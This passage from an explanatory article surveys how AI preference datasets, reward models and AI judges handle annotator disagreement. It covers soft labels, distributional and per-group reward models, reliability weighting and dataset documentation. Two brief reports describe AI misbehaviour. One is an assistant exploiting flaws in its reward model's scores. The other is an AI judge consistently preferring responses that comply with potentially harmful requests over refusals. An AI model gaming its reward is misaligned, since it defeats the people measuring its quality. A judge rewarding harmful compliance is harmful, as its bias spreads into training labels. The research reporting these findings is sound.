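The 0.405 figure applies to a pair whose votes the model has seen. A working reward model has to score new responses, so it must predict from the text alone whether people would disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can do this by training models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on either the majority labels or every annotator's vote from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They then tested each model on 500 pairs it had not seen.

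The first two rows of the table show the average probability that the model assigned to the response it favoured. The last row shows the chance that a sharply divided pair has a smaller score gap than a pair on which annotators agreed. Random guessing would give 50%.

| | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
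| Annotators agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Divided pair has the smaller gap | 45.8% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 48.9% |

Training on every vote made the models less confident on all pairs, including those where people agreed, but not especially on divided pairs. All four figures in the last row are slightly below 50%, but the MultiPref test probably included only about 55 sharply divided pairs, so the shortfall could be due to chance. Either way, a developer can't use the size of the gap to find the disputed answers.

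The result was slightly less stark for a second type of model, which predicts scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on combined labels, the average score gap was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.34 on sharply divided pairs and 0.86 on ties. The model responded a little to disagreement, but its gap on sharply divided pairs was still closer to the gap on agreed pairs than to the gap on ties.

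These models may have difficulty partly because they are small and were trained on about 10,000 pairs, too few to learn which subjects divide people. But distributional reward models trained on the same data found divided pairs better than chance, so the texts contain some clues that the standard models didn't use. Size alone may not help much either, since Skywork's larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

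### AI judges and the answers they favour

Developers also use AI judges to compare assistants, and these judges can declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave one judge the instructions from a popular benchmark and counted how often it named a winner.

| Annotators' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
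| Sharply divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named fewer winners when most people saw no difference, so it wasn't simply avoiding ties. On MultiPref, it named a winner about as often when people were divided as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named fewer winners on divided pairs overall, but not on sharply divided ones.

An AI judge can often reasonably name a winner even when people disagree. If three people prefer A and one prefers B, a judge that picks A agrees with the majority. The problem is that its verdict looks the same as it would if all four had preferred A.

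The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of responses on disputed prompts. When one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both refused, a response that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while one that plainly said it could not comply won 22%. An assistant trained to refuse briefly and firmly would therefore lose points, even if many people prefer such refusals.

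Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same problem in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge on requests from real users. They used one of their distributional reward models to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. On 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six other cases, an assistant asked the user to clarify a vague request, and it lost in five of them. These samples are small, but 21 out of 21 is hard to attribute to chance. The driving question is also vague, so an assistant that first asked why the father got lost might be judged worse than one that guessed.

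These leanings enter preference data when builders use a judge's outputs as labels. A preference wins a vote among human annotators only if a majority shares it, whereas a judge's tendency to reward compliance can decide the labels for a whole category of prompts without any vote.

Running an AI judge several times doesn't recover the disagreement between people that consensus labels leave out. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that AI judges' scores for the same text varied between runs, and were almost arbitrary in the worst case. If a judge picks A in six runs out of ten, the split may reflect the judge's own instability, and it would be a coincidence if 60% of people also preferred A.

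### Testing a judge when several ratings are acceptable

Developers usually test an AI judge by collecting several human ratings per item, combining them into one label and counting how often the judge matches that label. As with the medical reference standards, a judge can lose points for disagreeing with a doubtful label. Here the label can be doubtful even if no rater made a mistake, because more than one rating may be acceptable.

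Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe how raters arrive at their ratings in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the first version of their paper on choosing AI judges. Each rater has a set of answers they would consistently accept if they were careful. Lapses of attention change some of these sets. Raters who accept more than one answer then have to pick one, and the dataset contains only what they picked.

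Suppose ten people have to say whether Response B respects the father, yes or no. Three would accept only "yes", three would accept only "no", and four think either answer is reasonable. If three of those four happen to click "no", the label is "no" by six votes to four, and a judge that answers "yes" is marked wrong even though seven of the ten people accept its answer. If the same three had clicked "yes", the label would have been "yes", and a judge that answered "no" would have been marked wrong. The judges' scores therefore depend on which answer the people who accept both happen to click.

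Forced choices can't show which raters had no firm view, so Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, adding an "either" option can record the same information. They assume in their model that all raters have the same error rates and break ties the same way, which probably isn't true of people as varied as the raters in DICES.

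They also recommend testing judges on the decisions developers will use them to make. For example, a company might block a response if at least half of people would consider it toxic. A judge is useful here if it blocks the same responses the public would, even if it often misses the majority's exact rating. A judge that matches more of the labels can still be a worse filter if it decides borderline cases differently from people.

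Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges in the final version of the paper. The 31% loss from choosing a judge the usual way was the largest they found, so a developer won't necessarily lose that much on every task. The risk is greatest on tasks where many raters would accept more than one answer.

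## What a preference dataset should record

Letting raters mark every answer they find acceptable is useful only if the dataset keeps what they marked. Most medical panels have not developed good records of disagreement, despite having had decades to do so.

### How medical panels report disagreement

In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies in which two or more experts settled on each patient's diagnosis. Only 29 of these (36%) included any information about how the panel handled disagreements, and key information about the panel's methods was incomplete in 67 (83%).

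The missing rule for settling disagreements can change the diagnoses. Some panels called in another expert, and others took a majority vote. In one study of 206 patients, the panel counted the disease as absent whenever its members disagreed. If a new test correctly found the disease in a patient the panel had disagreed about, it would be marked wrong, and readers who didn't know the rule couldn't tell why.

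The review covers papers published up to May 2012. Panels that discussed each patient together from the start may have had no separate votes to report. Bertens and colleagues settled their own disagreements about the papers by discussion and didn't measure how often they had agreed.

Some researchers still don't keep individual judgments. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* (Vaira, Lechien and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 100 photographs of mouth lesions and ten of healthy mouths. A panel of five clinicians discussed each photograph until they agreed unanimously, and the researchers didn't keep anyone's individual opinion. ChatGPT's diagnosis matched the panel's for 85 of the 100 lesions. The panel judged ten of the other 15 diagnoses plausible.

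Without the individual opinions, nobody can calculate a kappa for the panel or find out whether a clinician at first favoured one of those ten plausible diagnoses. If one did, some of ChatGPT's "errors" were positions that a specialist with over 20 years' experience had also taken. Vaira and colleagues acknowledge the gap and advise future researchers to record individual assessments, which for this study would have meant 550 short answers.

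Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *The LEADING guideline*, list 20 things that researchers should report about an expert panel. Several concern disagreement:

- whether the experts judged each case alone before discussing it
- how closely experts, or separate panels, agreed
- how the panel settled disagreements, why it chose that method, and whether problems such as unequal power arose

Other items cover the experts' backgrounds, instructions, training and conflicts of interest, and whether they knew the result of the test being evaluated. Eijsbroek and colleagues checked 30 studies from 2022 and 2023 against the list and found that 33% of the items were missing on average. Most of the studies gave no measure of agreement.

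In a study by Eijsbroek and colleagues, one researcher rated the reporting in 30 papers, and a second rated six of them. After discussing their differences, they changed 19% of the first researcher's ratings for those six, mostly from "sufficient" to "insufficient". Because the study published these changes, readers can see that the ratings may overstate the quality of reporting in the 30 papers.

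However, the guideline allows researchers who can't calculate agreement to explain why instead, so a team that discarded its votes could still comply. Builders of preference datasets can do better by including every vote in the data file.

### A record for one comparison

Each field in the record below answers a question that the consensus label leaves open.

| What to record | Question it answers |
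| --- | --- |
| Every original vote, made before any discussion | How did people divide before anyone combined or changed their judgments? |
| A pseudonymous code for each annotator | Are the same people outvoted each time? |
| "Equal" and "unsure" as possible votes, and a separate mark for each acceptable response | Did the annotator have a preference, and would the other response also do? |
| Strength of preference | Did people with slight preferences outvote people with strong ones? |
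| A reason, written while both responses are visible | Did the annotator misread something, or weigh it differently? |
| Repeat votes, with dates | Would the same person choose the same response again? |
| Version of the prompt and instructions | Did everyone answer the same question? |
| Adjudication log: votes before and after, who decided, and on what ground | Did the decision correct a mistake or choose between views? |

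A preference dataset should identify each annotator by a pseudonymous code in place of a name, and the code should stay the same across the dataset so that analysts can tell which ratings came from the same person. If one strict annotator rates 100 responses, all 100 ratings reflect that person's strictness, and treating them as if they came from 100 people makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

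In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by simulating comparisons between two models, one deliberately made worse. They drew the ratings from real datasets, including DICES, and calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference that large by chance if the models were equally good. With 5,000 DICES ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they kept each person's ratings together. For a dataset of online comments rated in batches, some comparisons needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 when they accounted for the raters. Public benchmarks often omit the rater codes needed for this check.

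A preference dataset should record ties separately, because forced choices can make indifferent annotators look divided. It should also record whether each response is acceptable, since an annotator can prefer one response and still think the other is a good answer.

The wording of the instructions can change the votes even when the material stays the same. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say an outfit broke the rule than to say it had the forbidden features. Annotators who worked before a change of instructions may therefore disagree with those who worked after it, even if they hold the same views. Fleisig and colleagues also want dataset builders to document how they selected annotators, how many items each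 annotator labelled, and why they removed any annotators or data.

The most important entry in the adjudication log is the reason for the decision. An adjudicator may have corrected a slip, clarified the instructions, added a fact, applied a convention or made a value judgment. A later developer will probably want to keep the corrections, but may have good reason to revisit the value judgments. The log should also record whether the adjudicator saw the annotators' votes and names, because these can influence the decision.

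### The driving case with its record

Suppose the builders keep this record while they check the ten annotators as described earlier. They ask everyone to vote again after two weeks. If an annotator votes the same way both times, the builders point out the sentence about getting lost.

| Annotator | First vote | Would also accept the other response | Second vote | After rereading the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
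| 1 | A, strongly | No | A | B |
| 2 to 5 | A, strongly | No | A | A |
| 6 | A, slightly | Yes | B | Not asked |
| 7 | B, slightly | Yes | A | Not asked |
| 8 to 10 | B, strongly | No | B | B |

Annotators 6 and 7 changed their votes, but they had already marked both responses as acceptable. Their votes were never strong evidence for A or B, and the acceptability mark shows this without a second vote.

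The log explains the other changes. It also includes a ruling by a senior colleague, in case the company needs one label.

| Step | Before | After | Who decided | Ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second vote | 6 A, 4 B | 5 A, 3 B, 2 unsettled | Annotators 6 and 7 | No new information |
| Missed sentence | 5 A, 3 B, 2 unsettled | 4 A, 4 B, 2 unsettled | Annotator 1 | Corrected a mistake |
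| New prompt, which adds that the road was closed | 4 A, 4 B, 2 unsettled | 5 A, 3 B, 2 unsettled | Annotator 8 | Added a fact |
| Ruling on the original prompt | 4 A, 4 B, 2 unsettled | B | Senior colleague | Value judgment: strangers' safety comes first |

The annotators with settled views are tied on the original prompt, which doesn't mention a closed road. Adding the latest votes of annotators 6 and 7 makes the count five to five.

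A majority vote at the start would have produced label A, while the senior colleague's ruling produces B. With the full record, a developer can see that neither label has majority support on the original question and can use a soft label of 50% instead. A developer who agrees with the senior colleague can still use B, but as a policy that someone chose and can defend.

### What public datasets release

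Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, propose several of these practices. They argue that builders should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck" in German), because it expresses the variety of human values. They want builders to release each annotator's votes and to collect ratings and other feedback alongside comparisons. They also recommend recruiting annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, by first defining the population and then setting quotas for its groups. When someone has to make a single decision, they suggest following the courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and publish any dissents with it.

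Xu and colleagues present no new experiments, and they concede that separating errors from legitimate disagreement is still difficult, even with written reasons. A builder can still accept their proposals without valuing disagreement in itself. Anyone who considers it noise can compute a majority label from the individual votes in seconds, but nobody can recover the votes from a dataset that records only the label.

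Practice varies among the public datasets already discussed.

| Dataset | Judgments per item | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Combined scores at first, individual annotations since an update |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 to 5 | The three scores that agree most, with reasons |
| MultiPref | 4 | Individual votes |
| PRISM | 1 | Individual scores, with detailed background information |
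| Community Alignment | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Individual choices |
| DICES (safety ratings, not preferences) | 104 | Individual ratings, with rater codes and backgrounds |

This list makes the field look better than it is. Xu and colleagues note that major preference datasets have either one annotator per comparison or a single combined label. They also cite an analysis that found developers of major models almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Detailed background information like PRISM's is also rare in public preference data, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026).

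Researchers who want vote shares have to work around gaps in the data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) could use only a small part of one dataset, because most comparisons in it had a single label. For another dataset, it counted the preferences of several reward models as votes. Such votes may be adequate for testing a training method, but they provide no evidence about how people disagree.

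### More votes or more prompts

Keeping the votes that annotators have already cast takes almost no effort, but collecting more votes per pair leaves fewer votes for new pairs. The table shows how many pairs 10,000 votes can cover at different numbers of votes per pair, and how often all the annotators would agree on a pair that divides the population 60 to 40.

| Votes per pair | Pairs covered | Chance that a 60–40 pair looks unanimous |
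| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 28% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

When 60% of people prefer one response in a pair and 40% prefer the other, three votes, a common number, will all agree more than a quarter of the time, and the label will show no disagreement. Ten votes nearly always show that people disagree, but they measure the split only roughly. The standard error is about 15 percentage points, so a true 60% can easily appear as 50% or 70%.

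Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how many votes per example a model needs in training. The data were 3,113 sentence pairs, and 100 people had judged how the sentences in each pair were related. Kohli trained a small language model on samples of 3 to 100 votes per pair, then tested it on new pairs. For predicting how the votes divided, ten votes per pair gave 87% to 95% of the improvement over majority labels that 100 votes gave. Learning which pairs people disagreed about most took 20 to 50 votes per pair.

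The difference makes sense because small samples often miss small minorities. If 5% of people hold a view, a sample of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them, compared with 8% for a sample of 50. Kohli expects the general pattern, but not the exact numbers, to hold elsewhere. The experiment did not ask anyone to compare AI responses.

Kohli also tried treating every majority label as uncertain by the same small amount, which requires no extra votes. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was between 0.45 and 0.49, no better than with ordinary majority labels. With all 100 votes, it was 0.64. When all the labels are equally uncertain, the model can't learn from them which pairs people dispute.

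The number of ratings per item needs a separate calculation for test data. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons of two models under a fixed budget of human ratings, using patterns of disagreement from five real datasets. When the models were compared by majority label, collecting one or two ratings per item and covering as many items as possible usually worked best. When they were compared by how well they matched the spread of human answers, far more than ten ratings per item usually worked best. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) similarly reports that, across seven datasets and three measures, the smallest sufficient budget used at least 25 ratings per item in 16 of 21 cases.

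These results are a poor reason to collect 80 ratings on everything. In the simulation based on DICES, 500 ratings were enough to compare models by the spread of answers if 80 people rated each conversation, but that covers only about six conversations. In the simulation, any six conversations are a fair sample of the rest, whereas six real prompts can't cover subjects as varied as medicine, religion, coding and elderly drivers. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their recommendations by collecting new data. A training set needs even more variety than a set used to compare models, because a reward model has to score responses on subjects its builders never thought of.

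A limited budget is probably best spent on a mixed design, with one vote on most pairs and several on the rest. With 10,000 votes, the builders could collect one vote on each of 7,000 pairs and ten on each of another 300. The single votes cover a wide variety of pairs and preserve the overall proportions of opinion. The repeated votes show how often people disagree and on which subjects, so the builders know where to buy more votes.

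They should choose the 300 pairs at random. Collecting two votes on each pair and adding more only when those two differ would save money, but two annotators will agree on a 60–40 pair 52% of the time, so more than half of these disputed pairs would get no further votes.

Repeat votes take less work to collect. If 200 annotators each judge 100 pairs and then judge five of them again, the workload rises by 5%. Those 1,000 repeats would show how often people make the same choice twice, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Five repeats per person are too few to judge any individual, so the dataset's builders shouldn't use them to dismiss annotators.

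### Privacy and background questions

The annotator code is the most useful field after the vote, and also the riskiest. A single vote on whether an old man should drive reveals little about the person who cast it, but hundreds of votes under the same code, on religion, politics and family life, make up a detailed profile. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most prolific completed 249. Zhang and colleagues at Meta aimed to collect data that nobody could trace back to an individual, but tracing gets easier as each person's record grows.

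Background information increases the risk of identifying a rater. DICES has nine white men among its 104 raters. Splitting them into three age bands leaves an average of three per band, and adding a home state or occupation could easily single one out. An outsider would still need a way to link that person to the dataset, but a written reason such as "I took my own father's keys after his accident in March" might be enough for a relative or colleague to recognize him.

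Builders can reduce the risk without discarding the votes. They can edit identifying details out of the reasons, use broad age bands, and issue new codes for each dataset so that nobody can link a person's records across projects. They can publish votes and codes openly but give background information only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. If even the codes seem too risky, builders can calculate how often each annotator was outvoted and publish the distribution. Other researchers would have to trust the calculation, but they would know whether the same people were repeatedly outvoted.

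Limiting how many items each person annotates helps with privacy and stops a few prolific annotators from dominating the dataset, but it leaves builders with less evidence about whether any one person's judgments are consistent.

Fleisig and colleagues also warn that collecting more information from minority groups can burden them unfairly if the resulting system doesn't serve them any better. That is a good reason to ask only for information that someone plans to use.

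Demographic categories are useful for checking whom the builders recruited and whether a group is repeatedly outvoted. But they predict individual judgments poorly, so it makes sense to also ask, as Fleisig and colleagues advise, about whatever is likely to divide people on the task.

For the driving case, the dataset's builders could ask each annotator how likely a serious accident would have to be before a family should take away the keys. The answers, such as 10% or 20%, would probably explain more of the votes than age or gender would, and reveal much less about who the annotators are.

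## Ways to train on the disagreement that remains

After builders have corrected annotators' mistakes and clarified the prompts, they still have to decide what the model should learn from a real split. Suppose all ten annotators in the driving case kept their votes through every check, so the six-to-four split reflects a genuine difference in values. The simplest training methods need only the vote shares. Others require a record of who cast each vote, and one leaves training unchanged and accounts for disagreement when the assistant picks a response.

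### Vote shares as labels

Soft labels require several votes per pair and almost no change to the training method. The target for the driving pair becomes 60% for A instead of 100%, which gives the score gap of 0.405. Fang and colleagues trained two reward models on MultiPref that differed only in whether the labels were soft. They tested both models on RewardBench, where each pair has one designated better response, and on PPE-P, which records people's votes.

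| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probability and what people chose, so lower is better. A model that predicted 50% every time would score 0.25. The majority-label model did worse than that because it was so often confident and wrong, while the soft-label model did slightly better. Training on majority labels gave better results on RewardBench here, but soft labels gave better results on both benchmarks when the training data came from HelpSteer3.

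Soft labels also helped when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train an assistant. The assistant trained with the majority-label model soon began to exploit flaws in the scores, and its answers got worse. Another reward model scored those answers, so this is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

The main weakness of soft labels is that they reproduce any errors in the votes that the builders missed. They are also crude when votes are few. Three votes can only produce a target of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a pair that divides people 60 to 40 can't get the right label.

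In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues train the assistant directly on soft labels, without a reward model, and account for the strength of each vote. A clear preference for A counts as 0.9, a slight one as 0.7 and a tie as 0.5, so even a unanimous vote gives a target below 1. If five annotators clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A, three clearly prefer B and one slightly prefers B, the plain average is 0.58.

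But Pan and colleagues weight the votes instead of taking a plain average. They first estimate a consensus, starting from the median and reducing the weight of annotators who are far from it, to zero if necessary. Each annotator's closeness to this consensus then affects how much their vote counts. In the driving case, the median is on A's side, so the four would look like outliers before anyone had checked whether they were mistaken.

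### Five ways to combine the same ratings

The most direct comparison of ways to handle disagreement uses the ratings Ali and colleagues collected in the US and Germany. The participants gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 responses, about three per response. The researchers combined these ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored how toxic the models' answers were.

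| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal and that suppressing minority views weakens alignment.

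The second row makes that conclusion doubtful. Averaging gives each response a single label and hides the disagreement as much as a vote does, yet it worked about as well as keeping every rating. A simpler explanation is that both methods use all the information in the ratings, while a majority vote on a five-point scale ignores how far the other ratings were from the winning one. This fits a related experiment, in which five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225, and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198.

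The amount of data probably matters too. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 responses, so the full-consensus version would have contained only about 260. Its poor result may be due more to having so few examples than to requiring consensus.

A model could also become less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard and still give everyone the majority's answer. So the experiment is a good reason to stop discarding ratings, but it doesn't show that a model trained on all of them serves minorities better.

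### Predicting how far people will differ

A distributional reward model gives each response an average score and a spread. The Mean-Var model of Zhang and colleagues needs several votes per pair, including ties and the strength of each preference. It treats the difference between two responses' scores as a bell curve and divides the curve into regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the share of the curve in each region matches the share of votes for that option.

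Two bell curves can both put A ahead of B for about 60% of people and still describe very different groups.

| | Deep split | Near indifference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average difference in score | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| A significantly better | 50% | 5% |
| A slightly better | 7% | 30% |
| Tie | 7% | 46% |
| B slightly better | 6% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 30% | 2% |

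The left column is close to the driving case. An ordinary reward model would give both groups the same gap of about 0.4.

In tests on MultiPref, an ordinary reward model had a 45.8% chance of rating a sharply divided pair as more disputed than an agreed one. The method raised this chance, called the AUROC, to 61.5%. Accuracy at predicting which response an annotator preferred hardly changed, from 66.3% to 66.4%. An earlier version of the method, which ignored ties and preference strength, reached only 53.3% accuracy, so builders seem to need to record both.

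An AUROC of 0.615 is an improvement, but it isn't good enough to sort a dataset. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are sharply divided. If the disagreement scores of divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half of the divided pairs will also flag about a third of the rest. Out of 1,000 pairs, it would flag about 360, of which 55 would be sharply divided.

A bell curve also has only one peak, so it describes two opposing camps poorly. If six people rate a response 9 out of 10 and four rate it 2, the average is 6.2, a score that nobody gave. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that assigns a probability to every possible rating, so it can put one peak at 9 and another at 2. But the model learns from pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected", and its training pushes the chosen response's ratings up and the rejected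 one's down. If the labels come from a majority vote, nothing in them would produce a second peak.

### Separating quality from disagreement

Zhang and colleagues use ties and preference strengths to set the scale that plain pairwise votes don't determine. Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for passing a low standard of quality and one for passing a high standard.

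spread = (high cutoff − low cutoff) / (z_low − z_high)

average = low cutoff + spread × z_low

Here z_low and z_high are the positions on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of people who think the response meets each standard. Suppose the cutoffs are 0 and 1. If 80% of people call Response A acceptable and 50% call it good, A has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 1.2. If 60% call Response B acceptable and 40% call it good, B has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 2.0. The model predicts that 59% prefer A, close to the actual vote, and that B is more divisive.

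Acceptability marks in a good preference dataset would suit this well. Fang and colleagues had no such marks, so they took the extra labels from another reward model or an AI judge. A single AI score with two cutoffs contains no disagreement between people, so it is hard to know what the resulting spread measures.

The gains are also uneven. A model trained on MultiPref with labels from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for the soft-label model. On PPE-P, which uses human votes, it scored slightly lower than the soft-label model, 58.2% against 59.3%. The RewardBench gain may come partly from the judge's knowledge of what a good answer looks like, which the soft-label model never received.

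### A reward model for each group

If the dataset identifies annotators by a code, builders can train several reward models, one for each group of annotators. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without knowing the groups in advance. The algorithm starts with two reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that better predicts their votes. It then retrains each model on its own annotators and repeats both steps until no annotator changes models. Builders still have to choose the number of groups.

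To train one assistant with two reward models, Chakraborty and colleagues borrow an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. At each step, training improves the assistant for whichever group currently gets the lower reward.

In the driving case, suppose each group gives its favorite response 1 point and the other response 0. If the assistant gives A with probability p, the six who prefer A get p on average and the four who prefer B get 1 − p. An assistant trained to maximize the lower of these two scores would give A and B equally often. It would do the same if the split were 99 to 1. If both groups gave 0.6 to Response D, which lets the father drive only in daylight, the assistant would always choose D.

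A single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users with conflicting instructions about what makes a good answer. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the single model predicted the larger group's choices 71.6% of the time and the smaller group's 42.0%, which is worse than guessing.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. On one set of preferences, the assistant trained for the worst-off group beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. The fairer comparison is with an assistant trained with a single reward model on equal numbers from each group, because the grouping experiment also used equal numbers. Its rates were 56.0% and 52.0%, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% when the single model was trained on the ten-to-one data. There were only 50 test prompts,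 and GPT-4 was also the judge. The algorithm sorted the simulated users perfectly after four rounds, but real people rarely stick to one instruction, and even members of the most cohesive groups in DICES often disagreed.

A deeper problem is that the rule compares rewards between groups, but votes provide no common scale. If training happened to place all of the four's scores 5 points lower, the gaps between those scores would stay the same, but the four would always count as worst off and the assistant would always give B. The rule also protects any group, including one that wants the assistant to mock a religious minority, so builders have to exclude harmful preferences first.

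Some researchers go further and predict each annotator's choice separately. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which this approach recovered minority viewpoints that a majority vote had lost. For the driving case, such a model would predict ten choices, six for A and four for B, and developers could decide how to combine them. But it needs many votes from each person, and it can't predict much about a new user whose preferences weren't in its training data.

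Training on only one group's ratings changes a model's behavior, but perhaps less than builders expect. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The gap between keeping all ratings and using only the majority rating was larger, at 0.084.

### Deciding who is reliable

A more traditional approach treats disagreement as a sign that some annotators are more reliable than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every pair has one hidden true preference. Its method guesses these preferences from the votes, estimates how often each annotator matches them, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats. Huang and colleagues add that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and needn't be the only correct answer.

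The method then weights each pair by how far the reliable annotators agree:

weight = ½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote (0 for a unanimous vote, 1 for an even split), and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88. If all ten annotators are equally reliable, the driving pair gets 0.51, so it has less influence on training, but its label is still entirely A.

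Weighting votes by estimated reliability can hide a consistent minority. Suppose a dataset consists entirely of questions like the driving case, where the same six annotators always vote one way, the same four always vote the other way, and there are no ties. If the calculation starts from the majority vote, as such calculations usually do, the six match the hidden preference every time and the four never do, so their estimated reliabilities are 100% and 0%. The reliability-weighted vote is then unanimous, and the driving pair gets a weight of 0.88, as if all ten people had agreed.

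The votes are equally consistent with the four always being right and the six always being wrong, so only the starting point favors the six.

Real datasets also contain factual questions, which weaken the effect but create another problem. Suppose half of the pairs are factual and every annotator gets 90% of them right, while the other half divide the annotators by values as before. The estimated reliability is now 95% for the six and 45% for the four. On the driving pair, the weighted vote becomes 76% for A. On the factual pairs, the method treats votes from the four as about as reliable as coin tosses, even though the four are as accurate as the six on those pairs.

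The more consistent a minority is, the more likely the method is to treat it as unreliable. Builders could guard against this by estimating reliability on factual pairs alone. An annotator who scores well on those pairs but is often outvoted on values probably holds a minority view, while one who does badly on both may be careless.

Huang and colleagues report better results on most of their tests. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref, their method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the pairs that annotators were least confident about raised it to 45.2%, so about half of the gain didn't require estimating anyone's reliability. The method also increased the share of MultiPref pairs classified as ties from 12% to 29%, and removed those pairs from training. Cleaner data of this kind can improve an assistant on average,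 but a single win rate wouldn't show whether the assistant had become worse for a minority.

### Declining to rank

Builders can also leave two responses unranked when too many people would object to ranking them. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts items into tiers and compares only items in different tiers. Builders set a dissent limit, the largest share of people that any comparison may overrule, and the algorithm makes as many comparisons as it can within that limit. In the driving case, A ranks above B if the limit is 40% or more. If the limit is lower, A and B share a tier and neither is labeled better.

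The tiers can also hide agreement. In the earlier example with Response C, selling the car today, six people rank the responses A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A, so all ten prefer B to C. But with a dissent limit of 10%, B can't be placed above C, because no position for A would then stay within the limit. Putting A with B would rank it above C, which four people oppose, and putting it with C would rank it below B, which six oppose. All three responses therefore end up in a single tier, which no longer shows the unanimous preference for B over C. Builders can avoid this by applying the dissent limit to each pair separately, but they then lose the guarantee that the comparisons form a consistent order.

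Kadekodi and colleagues tested the method on the toxicity ratings in DICES, training on five people's ratings and testing on 118 other people's. Labels from the tiers conflicted with the five raters' judgments 28.2% of the time on average, compared with 37.8% for majority labels. A model trained on the tiers had a 39.9% error rate on the 118 people's ratings, compared with 44.5% for one trained on Borda counts.

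These results come from a dissent limit just below 50%, which withholds as little as possible. Much of the gain may come from using several tiers of toxicity instead of a plain yes or no. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a strict limit, which would protect a minority of four in ten.

The method also needs nearly every participant to judge nearly every response. It treats missing votes as possible objections, so on a typical preference dataset, with a few votes per pair from different people, every response could land in the same tier. Kadekodi and colleagues accept this as a consequence of being cautious. A developer would then have no training signal, and the assistant would keep saying whatever it already tended to say.

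### Allowing for disagreement when choosing a response

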